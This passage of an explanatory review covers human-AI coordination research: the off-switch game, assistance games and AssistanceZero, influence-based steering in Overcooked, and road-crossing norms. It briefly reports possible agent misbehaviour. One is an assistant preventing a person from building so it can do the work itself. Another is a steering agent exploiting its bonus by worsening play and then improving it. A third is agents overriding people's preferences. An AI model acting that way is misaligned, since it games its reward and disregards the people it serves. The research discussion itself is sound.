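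If the agent is certain that the person wants the tomato, adding it is worth 10 and waiting can't be worth more. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by waiting for a human who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to wait if the human sometimes decides wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first communicates their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

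The last column of the table comes closest to training with a partner population. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot gains nothing by waiting if it treats the human as part of the environment, whose choice is random and unrelated to *U*. Carroll and colleagues' training treated the cloned human model in much this way. More varied partners would give the cooperator other patterns of behaviour to learn, but it can't learn from them that a person's refusal is a reason to stop unless its own reward depends on what its partner wants.

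This kind of deference has limits that seem right. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has quite accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so nobody would want to give the toddler an off switch.

### Assistants that have to work out the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more general version of this problem, which later researchers call an assistance game. As in *Overcooked*, two players act in a Markov game and receive the same reward. But the reward also depends on something that only the human knows:

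*r*ₜ = R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ),

where θ stands for what the human wants. The robot knows how likely different values of θ are before play starts, and learns more by watching the human. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

HSP's random preferences could serve as θ if the cooperator's ordinary reward were replaced with one based on its partner's hidden preference. An agent trained that way would help with the tomato soup even if that meant fewer soups overall.

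Assistance games are hard to solve, and most early experiments used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger game. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house and builds it with an assistant that can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

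Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. This resembles the cook who learns to leave onions on the counter, since in both cases doing nothing with the partner is safer than a joint effort that might fail. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. It built a little more, but they warn that such a reward could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

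The method separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each place, along with the person's next action. A search program uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the ordinary method built 7%.

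The assistant trained with a single model of human play, based on 18 recorded sessions by five people. Its training varied mainly the house, whereas FCP varies the partner's habits and keeps the goal fixed.

In the trial with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with the human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

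Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant had acted on its own estimate, then changed course because the person's action showed that the estimate was wrong, which is closer to deference than any of the *Overcooked* results.

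Laidlaw and colleagues did not test how far the assistant follows a person's lead. The reward depends only on the finished house, so the assistant would still finish the roof for a person who wanted to build it themselves. The hidden goal also stays the same throughout the game, whereas people change their minds. The assistant was trained on a particular collection of houses, so someone who wants something quite different may get confident help with the wrong building. This is the kind of mistake that led Milli and colleagues to recommend erring towards obedience.

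### The case for leading

An agent that always follows its partner's lead can be a poor partner. Sriraman and colleagues' FCP agent, and perhaps Jha and colleagues' agent too, lost points by going along with a partner's poor choices. A good cook working with a struggling beginner might reasonably take the lead instead, by starting to pass onions and hoping that the beginner catches on.

Sheng and Paleja train agents to do something like this. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), first trains five teams. The training rewards each cook for actions that make a useful response by a teammate more likely within the next four steps, and gives a bonus for playing differently from the other teams. A second network then watches the last 20 steps of a game and estimates the probability *p*(*m*) that the current players resemble team *m*. Each team has a quality score S(*m*) between 0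 and 1, based on how much reward it earned. The quality of the current play is

Q = the sum of *p*(*m*) × S(*m*) over the five teams.

Finally, the cooperator trains with members of these teams. It receives the task reward plus half of any increase in Q over the next ten steps.

For example, suppose there are only two teams, with quality scores of 1 and 0.2. If the current play has a 25% chance of resembling the better team, Q is 0.4. If that chance rises to 75% ten steps later, Q is 0.8 and the cooperator receives an extra 0.2. This is far less than the 20 points for a soup, but it comes much earlier. A fall in Q carries no penalty, so in principle an agent could keep collecting the bonus by letting the play get worse and then improving it again, though the small size of the bonus gives it less incentive to do so.

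The researchers tested IBTS with 30 people in three kitchens. Ten people each played with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one agent per pair. The players could not talk, and the game moved on only after every player had chosen a move, so nobody had to hurry.

With one person, IBTS scored 251 in Pipeline, compared with 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. With two people, it scored 479 in Forced Coordination, compared with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA. Of the 12 differences the researchers had planned to test, these four were statistically significant. With only ten people or pairs in each group, the trial could easily have missed smaller differences.

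The gains fit the idea that steering helps when a team has to complete many steps in sequence before it earns any reward, but the scores don't show that the agent led anyone. The gains could also come from IBTS's training partners, which differed from those of MEP and GAMMA and had learned to create opportunities for each other. A direct test would check whether people changed their plans after the agent acted, and whether they would have found the better plan on their own.

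The quality scores that guide steering also come from the reward that the training teams earned, so if a person prefers a slower way of working, the agent may steer them away from it. Sheng and Paleja warn that such agents could put the task ahead of people's preferences or encourage habits that are efficient but unwelcome. In their questionnaires, people trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones.

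### Taking turns to give way

People sometimes lead and sometimes follow, and a road-crossing game gives some idea of how they decide. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 short games among 96 people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both wanted to cross a junction first. Each started with 50 points, lost points by changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision cost the vehicle 100 points and the pedestrian 150. The players had separate scores, so this was not a common-payoff game, but both did badly if neither gave way.

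The researchers found three differences between games that went well and games that didn't. In good games, it became clear early who would cross first, and it was usually the player with the better starting position or speed. One player also claimed priority while the other yielded, whereas in poor games both pushed ahead or both hesitated.

The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for a large language model, then trained a small, fast program to imitate its decisions. When this program played with people, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than that of the human pairs and 12% higher than when people played with a program whose instructions put avoiding collisions first. In their earlier tests with recorded human play, language models given that instruction had avoided collisions but crossed first too rarely.

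The 43% is a rough comparison because the human pairs' score came from the original recordings, not from a group tested alongside the program. The 12% advantage over the cautious program is more relevant, because both programs played with people in the same trial. It suggests that an agent can yield too readily, even from the other player's point of view. People themselves earned more points with the program that followed the three principles than with any of the others.

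The researchers also paired each program with a copy of itself. Programs whose instructions left out the rule about starting advantage did worse, because two identical players need some difference between them to decide who goes first. Agents trained by self-play in the kitchen game settle such questions with an arbitrary habit. Here, both players could see who was better placed, so a stranger could reach the same answer.

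In another test among programs, Yang and colleagues trained agents to imitate the recorded players. Agents trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poor ones, apparently because the best games contained no examples of players recovering from a bad start. FCP's half-trained partners may help a cooperator for a similar reason.

An agent that follows these principles gives way when the person is better placed to go first, and expects the same in return. This is closer to following than to deference, since the agent never yields merely because the other player is human. A pedestrian who badly needed to cross first would have no way to tell the agent.
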